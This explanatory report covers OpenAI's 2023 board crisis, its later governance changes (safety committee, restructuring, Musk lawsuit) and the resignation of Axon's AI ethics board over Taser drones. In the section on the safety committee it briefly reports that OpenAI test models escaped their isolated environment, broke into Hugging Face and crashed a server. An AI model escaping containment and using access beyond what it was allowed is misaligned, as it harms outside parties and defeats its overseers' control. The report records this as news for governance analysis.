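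By Sunday, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The two exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. Altman was negotiating through D'Angelo over who might sit on a new board. When he asked for news at about half past two in the morning, Murati answered that things looked "very bad". The directors had taken her through all their reasons and would not give way. Altman asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. The messages don't show whether the directors had wavered or he had misread them. In a statement on Sunday, the directors stood by their decision and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

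On Monday Nadella, who had already promised Altman a job, said Microsoft would hire anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. Employees meanwhile signed a letter, with Murati's name first, threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Confino counted more than 700 signatures out of roughly 750 employees that evening. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, put the workforce at about 770, and Field gave a final count of more than 750 signatures, or about 97%.

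Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". The other three directors still had a majority on the now four-member board, but they held out for only one more day.

On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive with a new board. Its members would be Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Brockman returned as president, but neither he nor Altman rejoined the board at that point. The agreement took formal effect on 29 November.

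### The threat of mass departure

The directors could fire Altman, but they could not make anyone else stay, and OpenAI had little value without its researchers. It also depended on Microsoft for money and for the computing power that ran its models. Confino noted that Microsoft could withhold that computing power, though he described this as an option, not as a threat Nadella had made. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying.

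Whether a threat to quit succeeds depends on what the directors think would happen afterwards. Suppose they rate an intact OpenAI without Altman at 10, an intact OpenAI with him at 4, and an OpenAI without staff at 0. If m is the chance that the staff leave, standing firm is worth 10 × (1 − m) on average and giving way is worth 4. The directors should therefore give way once m passes 0.6, even if they think some signatories are bluffing.

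The threat would not work on a director who would rather see the company collapse than see Altman run it. If that director rates the empty company at 5, standing firm is never worse than giving in. Toner's reported remark about the mission comes close to this position. Murati described the directors in similar terms when she messaged Altman that they didn't care if everyone quit, because they just didn't want his "hand on agi". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which OpenAI was founded to build.

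Nadella's offer weakened this position because the staff would stay together and continue the same work at Microsoft, under Altman and with no nonprofit board above them. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's existing technology. A director who feared Altman's control over AI might rate the move to Microsoft at 2, below Altman's return to OpenAI. Standing firm is then worth 10 − 8m, and giving way becomes the better choice once m passes 0.75. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an employer willing to take everyone can lead even a director who would have accepted the company's collapse to give way.

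Nobody knows how many people would have left. Signing carried little risk. If the threat worked, nobody would have to leave, and anyone who had refused to sign might soon be working for Altman again. Murati was less sure of the staff's unity than the letter suggests. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public show of support, so that researchers would not leave for Musk or for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Almost nobody had to decide whether to leave. Pachocki and at least two other researchers who had left came back. In one of the messages from Altman and Taylor announcing his return, Altman told the company that it had not lost a single employee.

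The letter also solved the problem Weingast describes, in which supporters don't act because they expect others not to. Each signature made the next one safer. Employees who sided with the directors would have had to say so almost alone.

In 2017, while Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating with Musk over control of a future for-profit company, Musk argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to building AGI. That may be true of one person, but they did not consider what would happen if almost everyone threatened to leave together and another company was ready to hire them.

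### The employees' shares

The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to outside investors, at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

While Altman and Nadella were discussing a move to Microsoft, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated the cost of paying employees for their equity. According to the trial exhibits, his estimate was $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Even the lower figure averages about $32 million across 770 employees, although the holdings were surely very unequal.

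The evidence doesn't show whether staff were protecting their wealth or acting out of loyalty to Altman, distrust of the board or fear for their work, because all four motives would have led them to sign the same letter. Sutskever, who had more to lose than almost anyone, testified that he was not worried about his equity on the Saturday. Still, their shares gave the staff an unusually strong interest in the company's market value. The outside directors held no equity, which kept them independent but meant that they did not share that interest.

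### Secrecy and its costs

The directors had not prepared a successor who would defend their decision. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the announcement praised her at length. But according to Toner, Murati told the board that she did not want to serve as interim chief unless the directors could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati's own support would have made it legitimate. She testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati blamed the directors, whose process she considered neither trustworthy nor transparent. She had also pressed them for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The two accounts are compatible. Murati was waiting for the board to justify the dismissal and the board was waiting for her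 to support it, so nobody made the case for it to the staff.

The directors also had no other allies ready. They had not told Microsoft or the senior researchers of their plan, and the new chief executive, an outsider, could not win the support of either.

Secrecy explains much of this, and the directors had good reasons for it. The motion needed all four of its votes. If Altman had learned of the plan and won back Sutskever, the board would have split three to three and the motion would have failed. The directors already believed that Altman had tried to push out D'Angelo and had misquoted McCauley to get rid of Toner. Anyone they consulted might have warned him. But consulting so few people also left fewer who would defend the decision when it became public.

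The directors kept saying little after Friday, although they no longer had to keep the decision secret from Altman. They could have given the staff a short list of examples before most of them signed anything. They may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit or to protect the people who had confided in them. Murati, their most important informant, was also asking them to reverse the decision, and Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team about her part in it. Whatever the directors' reason, the staff had to weigh a vague accusation against their own experience of Altman.

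### The 2024 review

The agreement included an independent review. Taylor and Summers, acting as a committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

The lawyers concluded that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, and that the November announcement had accurately described the board's reasons, which did not include product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also criticised the former directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors had believed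 that the dismissal would ease the company's management problems and had not expected it to destabilise OpenAI. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his seat on the board.

Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They said they hoped the new board would hold the company to its mission.

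The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not show that the board was wrong to dismiss him. Few kinds of conduct oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, and directors may do so simply because they no longer trust what the executive tells them. The lawyers accepted that this board had lost that trust. The published summary does not address whether the loss of trust was justified. It also left out the cause, as Gerut (2024) observed in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Zilis told the court that this omission worried her more than anything else about the episode.

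The finding on product safety seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, since three of her six matters involved safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews and did not think the models were dangerous. But a board that can't rely on what it is told about safety reviews has a safety problem, even if no product has caused harm.

The committee's independence was also in question. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor had himself mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either Taylor or Summers. The circumstances of the review could matter even if it was unbiased, because by March 2024 a finding against Altman would have required the new board to reopen the crisis that had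 brought it to office.

### Was the power ever real?

Altman said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own kind. California Insider reports that Musk's lawyers brought up the remark at the trial. It can make the board's power sound purely formal.

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the organisation running without him. When the SADC Tribunal ruled against Zimbabwe, Mugabe ignored it. Altman, by contrast, lost his job at once, and only the directors who had fired him could reinstate him. He and Murati spent the weekend trying to change their minds, and early on Monday she told a Microsoft executive that they were close to getting the board to resign. Under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, Altman confirmed that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired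 him and appointed its successors. In return for the directors' consent, D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman at first stayed off the board, and the new directors promised a review.

A better-supported explanation is that the directors had a real power and used it badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and WilmerHale found that the directors did not foresee the turmoil. They greatly overestimated the chance that their decision would stand.

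It is less certain that better preparation would have saved the decision. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anybody, and both signed the letter. Murati criticised Altman severely under oath, yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. If the case against him did not persuade her, a longer announcement might not have persuaded several hundred people who had never dealt with the board. But she and Sutskever both said they feared that the company was about to collapse. That fear came from the revolt, so if the board had kept the staff calm on Friday, it might have kept their support too. A successor willing to defend the dismissal would probably have helped most. Even then, the directors would have faced Microsoft's offer and employees with billions of dollars at stake.

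Altman's supporters can argue that the reversal was a proper correction. The board answered to no shareholders or voters, so nobody else could stop it from making a disastrous mistake. The employees knew the company far better than the board's three part-time outsiders did, and nearly all of them opposed the decision. OpenAI's lawyers stressed this opposition at the trial.

This argument has two problems. First, OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit board so that it could put the mission ahead of commercial interests, and McCauley testified that when she joined, she believed the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. An investor's offer to hire the whole staff was that kind of pressure. Second, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing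 its mission, and that it should not tolerate a failure to give it complete and reliable information. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts they alleged, and the jury never ruled on those facts.

Most of the staff had not seen the evidence against Altman when they signed the letter. They were judging a one-sentence accusation, a chaotic weekend and their own prospects. If the directors had known of something much worse and said just as little about it, about as many employees would probably have signed. The revolt is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI's employees saw Altman and the board, but very weak evidence of whether the four directors were right to dismiss him.

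## Replacing the members and rewriting the rules: OpenAI's board since 2023

The directors who took over OpenAI's board in November 2023 had the same legal powers as the board that had just dismissed Altman. Both the membership and the rules have changed since then. A safety committee of the nonprofit can now stop the release of a model, and the power to dismiss the chief executive has moved to a separate company board.

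### New directors

Altman returned to the board in March 2024, so he again had a vote on his own supervision. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity, joined in June, as OpenAI (2024) announced. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI safety, joined later that summer.

Neowin listed nine directors in October 2025: Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Nakasone, Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Only D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman. Summers has since left, and OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer lists him.

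Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the board in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their arrival to a stock-market listing that OpenAI may attempt in 2027. In September the nonprofit added Paul Christiano, who until 2021 had led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human interests.

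### A safety committee inside the board

In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as members, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). At that point the committee could only advise the board. Its members also sat on the board, and Altman, the chief executive, helped write its advice.

OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024. Taylor and Altman left, and Kolter became chair, serving with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Company leaders now had to brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and it gained a share of the authority to delay releases. The directors set out its powers in a written consent dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published.

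This gave the committee more formal authority, but the directors could have taken it away as easily as they had granted it. They had rewritten the committee's role in under four months without needing anyone else's consent.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The corporation would run everything, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain is a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, but its statement quotes the legal documents at length.

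The plan would have removed the nonprofit's powers to dismiss and to halt. OpenAI said it aimed to raise capital and attract staff. The events of 2023 had given investors another reason to want the change, but OpenAI wanted so much capital that it would probably have sought the change anyway.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object, because they supervise charities that operate or incorporate in their states. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it had decided, after discussions with both offices, to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI also insisted in the letter that it was fully meeting its legal obligations. Taylor later acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in those talks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

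OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

### The power to dismiss

The Foundation owns a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it keeps both powers as long as it holds those shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

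Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's founding certificate allows this by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, its opponents need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7/74). At the October 2025 shareholdings, they could not reach that without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

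The memorandum gives the Foundation no direct power over the chief executive. A Delaware corporation's own board normally appoints and dismisses its chief executive, so if the Foundation wanted a new one, it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

Most of the same people sit on both boards, but their duties depend on which board they are acting for. As company directors, they must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, but on other matters they must balance it against shareholders' interests. WilmerHale found that a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, led to Altman's dismissal in 2023. If directors dismissed him today for the same reason, a court might well treat it as an ordinary business decision, in which they must consider investors' interests, a duty the 2023 directors did not have.

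### The power to halt

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Under the memorandum, a contract between the two gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model falls within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit the release. Managers therefore can't answer an objection just by showing that the model passed the company's own tests.

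An approval right is stronger than a right to object because the company should not release a model until the committee has agreed. Under a right to object, every model goes out if the committee never meets. It is unclear how far this applies at OpenAI, because the contract is not public and neither OpenAI nor the states have published a definition of "safety and security".

The memorandum also sets no time limit on a halt, no condition for ending one, and no procedure for handling a disagreement between the committee and the company over whether a safeguard is good enough. The Foundation could replace the company's directors if they defied a halt, but that would start a much bigger conflict.

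### The attorneys general's conditions

Both states agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. California's are in a signed agreement, which neither side can end without the other's written consent and which sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Several of them protect the Foundation's powers:

- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its Class N rights.
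- It must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of it, although the company's board decides who counts as independent.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

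The notice period gives the attorney general three weeks to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court before the change takes effect, but no power to veto it.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives similar terms, under which at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who were not on the company's board within a year. Christiano appears to fill the second place. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as only a non-voting observer at the company. California's slightly different wording calls for a "current" director. Read strictly, that could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, which Christiano was not.

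The main changes in formal authority are as follows.

| Question | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The nonprofit's board | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Who can remove directors? | A majority of the nonprofit's board | On the company's board: the Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within a yearly limit |
| Who can stop a release? | The nonprofit's board, through its control of the business | The Foundation's safety committee |
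| When does the mission outrank profit? | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
| Who governs artificial general intelligence? | The nonprofit | The company, subject to the powers above |
| What can the attorneys general enforce? | Charity law | Charity law and the 2025 conditions |

### The 2026 verdict

Musk's lawsuit threatened this arrangement within months. He asked the court to award tens of billions of dollars in damages, undo the restructuring, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found he had brought his claims too late.

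A claimant who misses the legal deadline for suing loses whether or not the complaint is justified. The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether the new structure serves that purpose, and whether the Foundation really controls the company. The jurors had heard evidence on these questions. Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses in one day, including the former safety employee Rosie Campbell, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

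Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). His missed deadline is unlikely to protect OpenAI from the states, because California's attorney general expressly reserved all rights when he agreed to the restructuring.

### Has anyone stopped anything?

The trial also produced the best evidence so far of how the committee uses its power. In a 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. He answered under oath in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

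In the published extracts, he did not identify the models or give the dates, reasons or length of the delays. The delays may have lasted a few days for an unfinished test or several months for a serious danger. No comparable evidence has emerged that the full board has blocked a plan over management's objections since 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company slowed some of its training in August 2026. In September OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described that decision as the company's own.

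The committee's part in the most serious known failure is unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed this kind of testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

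Control over releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's wider right to require safeguards might have prevented it, but only if its members had known what was happening.

### Hollowed out or firmer?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But its directors tried to do so in November 2023, and Kolter has since testified to the two delays. The membership of the two boards better supports Weissman's conclusion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards virtually identical and said that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman.

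If so, the Foundation's power to remove company directors is mostly a power of directors to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain adds that if most directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics more support at the trial when he testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". But he was answering a question about research staff, so the remark is weaker evidence than it looks.

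One argument that the check is now firmer is that the old one had little protection. Until October 2025 the directors could have voted to abolish the safety committee, and OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Two officials outside the company prevented that and put their terms in writing. Even Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the power to halt, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

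Each side is persuasive about a different power. The power to dismiss is weaker than it was in 2023, while the power to halt is better protected. But the conditions protect the committee's existence more than its decisions. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it changes the committee's authority. The California memorandum does not require anyone to tell them when the committee approves a risky model or when managers ignore its advice. It also would not stop the Foundation from filling the committee with directors who never object.

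The five measures of strength also give mixed results. The committee is ready to act, at least when it only wants a delay. It is unknown whether the full board would dismiss a chief executive again, because there is no public evidence that it has faced a provocation like the one in 2023.

Managers seem to have complied so far, but neither of the known requests met resistance, so neither was a contested use. Managers who accept a short delay may still fight a delay that would let a competitor launch first. Routine requests have some value because they keep the power from lapsing and make the next request seem normal.

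OpenAI's nonprofit once controlled the whole business. It now has special legal authority mainly over safety and security, though its authority in that area is more explicit than before.

The members have become more independent in some ways and less in others. Altman no longer sits on the committee, and neither Kolter nor Christiano has a vote on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Having published these views, he would find it awkward to approve everything.

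Vélez and Vince each run a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. The Foundation also has a financial reason to prefer speed. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, or about 17% a year. The committee's members must ignore this incentive when they judge a model's safety, but they depend on information from people who don't have to. They also serve part-time, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

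The last measure is how much people would risk by attempting another override. Anyone who tries to rewrite the committee's powers now risks a lawsuit from two states, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But nobody broke a rule to defeat the board in 2023. Employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them, and both could do the same again. Employees would have less reason to revolt over one delayed model than over the loss of Altman. A long halt shortly before a stock-market listing would give them a stronger reason, because it would threaten the value of their shares, as his dismissal did.

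## Resignation and abolition: what happens to advisory boards

OpenAI's safety committee can stop the release of a model, but most outside boards at technology companies can only give advice. The company usually picks the members, decides what to show them and can close the board whenever it likes. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial exception because a separate trust funds it.

Advisory boards at Google, Axon, Twitter and the US Department of Homeland Security all ended between 2019 and 2025. Only Axon's board had clearly opposed the organisation it advised and met open resistance, so it offers the best evidence of what happens after such a conflict. Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras.

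### Why resignation works only once

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving a declining organisation (exit) from staying to complain (voice). The possibility that members will leave gives their complaints more force.

A company gains credibility when respected experts agree to advise it. Members who resign in public take that credibility away, and journalists who would ignore another critical report will cover a walkout. Resignation therefore puts much more pressure on the company than advice does. Once members have resigned, though, the company has already received the bad publicity and has little more to fear from them.

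A board might tolerate rejected advice for years and then resign when the company bypasses it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company has just rejected its board's advice on a product. Ten more products will come before the board, and the members expect to change the company's plans for three of them. If each change is worth 1, staying is worth 3. Resigning has an even chance of stopping the current product, which would be worth 5, so resigning is worth 2.5 and the members should stay. If the company stops consulting them properly and they expect to change only one plan in ten, staying is worth 1 and they should resign.

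### Axon's board before 2022

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's purpose was to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon promised to let the board discuss any new technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it. Members could accept $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

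Axon's board members also signed confidentiality agreements, which covered products in development but not those Axon had made public. The members could therefore learn of a plan early, when it was easiest to change, but could not warn anyone outside. They had to keep the plan secret even if Axon dropped it.

Most of the civil rights advocates whom Axon invited to join its new advisory board refused. In April 2018, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP wrote to the board, arguing that some products were unethical whatever the safeguards, above all real-time face recognition on body cameras.

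Axon's AI ethics board had considerable influence at first. In June 2019 it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon pledged to follow that advice, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. Axon later adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a system that reads licence plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The Policing Project is a New York University centre founded by Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board.

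These successes don't show that Axon would have obeyed on a matter it cared about more. Public opposition had also pushed several big technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police, so Axon may have given up little by agreeing.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to build a Taser that could be attached to drones and robots, a project called ION. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's review, which took more than a year. The board decided to consider only the use its members found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser within range and might save the person's life.

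The members designed a trial with strict conditions. Local legislators would have to authorise it. A human would make every decision to fire, and a lock would prevent firing until a supervisor had confirmed that the law and the agency's policy allowed it. The police would also have to publish a report on each use.

The board then voted 8–4 against even this trial. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year. The majority doubted that the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies would follow them. Some members also feared that Axon's entry into the market would encourage competitors to sell armed drones with fewer restrictions.

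The board had 12 members at the time. Friedman and colleagues give that figure, and the votes add up to it. The board had 11 members in mid-2019 and grew when three people joined in 2020.

Everyone involved knew that Axon could go ahead anyway. The members had insisted on the safeguards partly so that their advice would still be useful if the company rejected their main recommendation.

### The announcement and the resignations

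On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later, Friedman called an emergency online meeting of the board, according to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted to present the drone as an answer to school shootings. In *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board.

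Axon announced on Thursday 2 June that it had begun developing the drones. It planned to place them in schools and other public buildings, perhaps in the ceilings, where remote operators could launch them using live camera feeds. The board had discussed this use only briefly and had never evaluated it, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance. The announcement, which Police Magazine carried, acknowledged that most of the board had opposed the earlier trial.

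By making the project public, Axon also freed the members to talk about it, and they criticised the plan openly while still on the board. Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead, so private pleas and public criticism had not yet changed his mind.

Over the next few days Axon paused the project and nine of the 12 members resigned, but accounts differ over which happened first. Fortune (2022) dates the pause to Sunday 5 June, a day before the date on the members' resignation letter. But the former members and the Associated Press report carried by MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, put the resignations first.

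Smith's announcement of the pause helps to reconcile the accounts. In it, he regretted that some members "have chosen to withdraw" before Axon could answer their questions, so he already knew they were leaving, although they didn't publish their letter until the next day. Their decision probably contributed to the pause, but a public outcry was also under way that weekend, and nobody can separate the two effects.

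Eight members had voted against the trial but nine resigned, so at least one person who had supported it left. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine explained that they objected to the surveillance and thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. Their resignations fit the calculation above, in which a board leaves once it expects little influence on later decisions.

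Smith replied that he had meant to start a conversation. He had promised in the announcement to listen to concerns for several years while development continued, and members who stayed could have taken part. His reply had some merit because Axon had no product to sell yet. But Friedman noted that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so it could easily have waited a few weeks for the board. Axon's promise to consult also covered technologies it was only considering, so Axon could break it without launching a drone.

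### What happened to the drone

Axon soon returned to the idea. In January 2023 Friedman said that the company was promoting weaponised drones at its own event that week (Policing Project, 2023). In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. In September a spokesperson told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in research and development and that none was for sale.

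In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still described the drone as a project Axon had paused after a national backlash. Axon had expected to show a working prototype by 2023.

The resignations may have contributed to this delay, but there are other plausible explanations. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser. Axon conceded that schools would have to cut openings in their doors for the drones to get through. The spokesperson also said in 2023 that interest was highest in other areas of public safety, which suggests that few schools wanted to buy the drones.

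Axon's wider drone business has grown quickly in the meantime. In 2024 it bought Dedrone, which detects and counters other people's drones. Dedrone now brings in more than $100 million a quarter, according to Critical Communications Review (2026). In November 2026 Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, a leading supplier of drones to American police (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026) reports that the deal covers the United States and Canada.

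The two companies are mainly selling "drone as first responder" systems, which send a drone ahead of officers to an emergency. These are not Taser drones, but if Axon decided to build an armed version, it would already have customers and equipment for one. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast in June 2026 that his company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. He was answering a question about soldiers, so his remark doesn't show what he would allow the police to do.

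Stopping Axon's project completely would not have kept armed drones out of schools. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026. Its drones are designed to crash into attackers and spray them with irritants. Some of the board's members had feared that Axon would lead others into this market, but a competitor was ready to enter while Axon's project was on hold.

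### What happened to the board

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which replaced both the board and a separate coalition of community leaders that Axon had formed on the board's advice. An Axon executive vice president led the new council. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which proposed that shareholders vote to end the drone project, complained that Smith still would not commit to following outside advice.

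A year later, The Markup found that the old board's reports and recommendations appeared to be gone from Axon's website. The web address for the board's operating principles led to Smith's letter about the pause. The Markup also found no public reports from the new council and no copy of its rules. Axon later released a council report for 2023. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent and says it reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year".

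The new council answers one criticism from 2018, when the civil rights coalition asked for a larger role for people who had been in prison or lived in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The council's American members have included two former prisoners and a woman who lost her son to gun violence, as well as several academics. They may understand the effects of policing better than many of their predecessors did. But the old board could propose its own subjects and publish its conclusions, and no company executive led it.

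The loss of the old board mattered most for face recognition. On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of the technology on body cameras. According to the Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, about 50 officers would wear the cameras, and software would compare the faces they recorded with watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. The officers would not learn of matches during the trial, because staff would analyse the results later at the station.

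In its 2019 report, the board had said that before it would lift its objection to face recognition, the technology had to become far more accurate and perform equally well across races and genders. The board also wanted an open democratic process before any city adopted it. Smith (2025) argued in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that accuracy had improved significantly and oversight rules had become clearer. He wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the new council, but he did not say whether the council had approved the trial.

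Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Edmonton's police sent their privacy assessment to the provincial regulator on the day of the announcement, so the regulator could not review it beforehand. Friedman objected, saying that Axon should publish its tests and that elected officials should have debated the matter.

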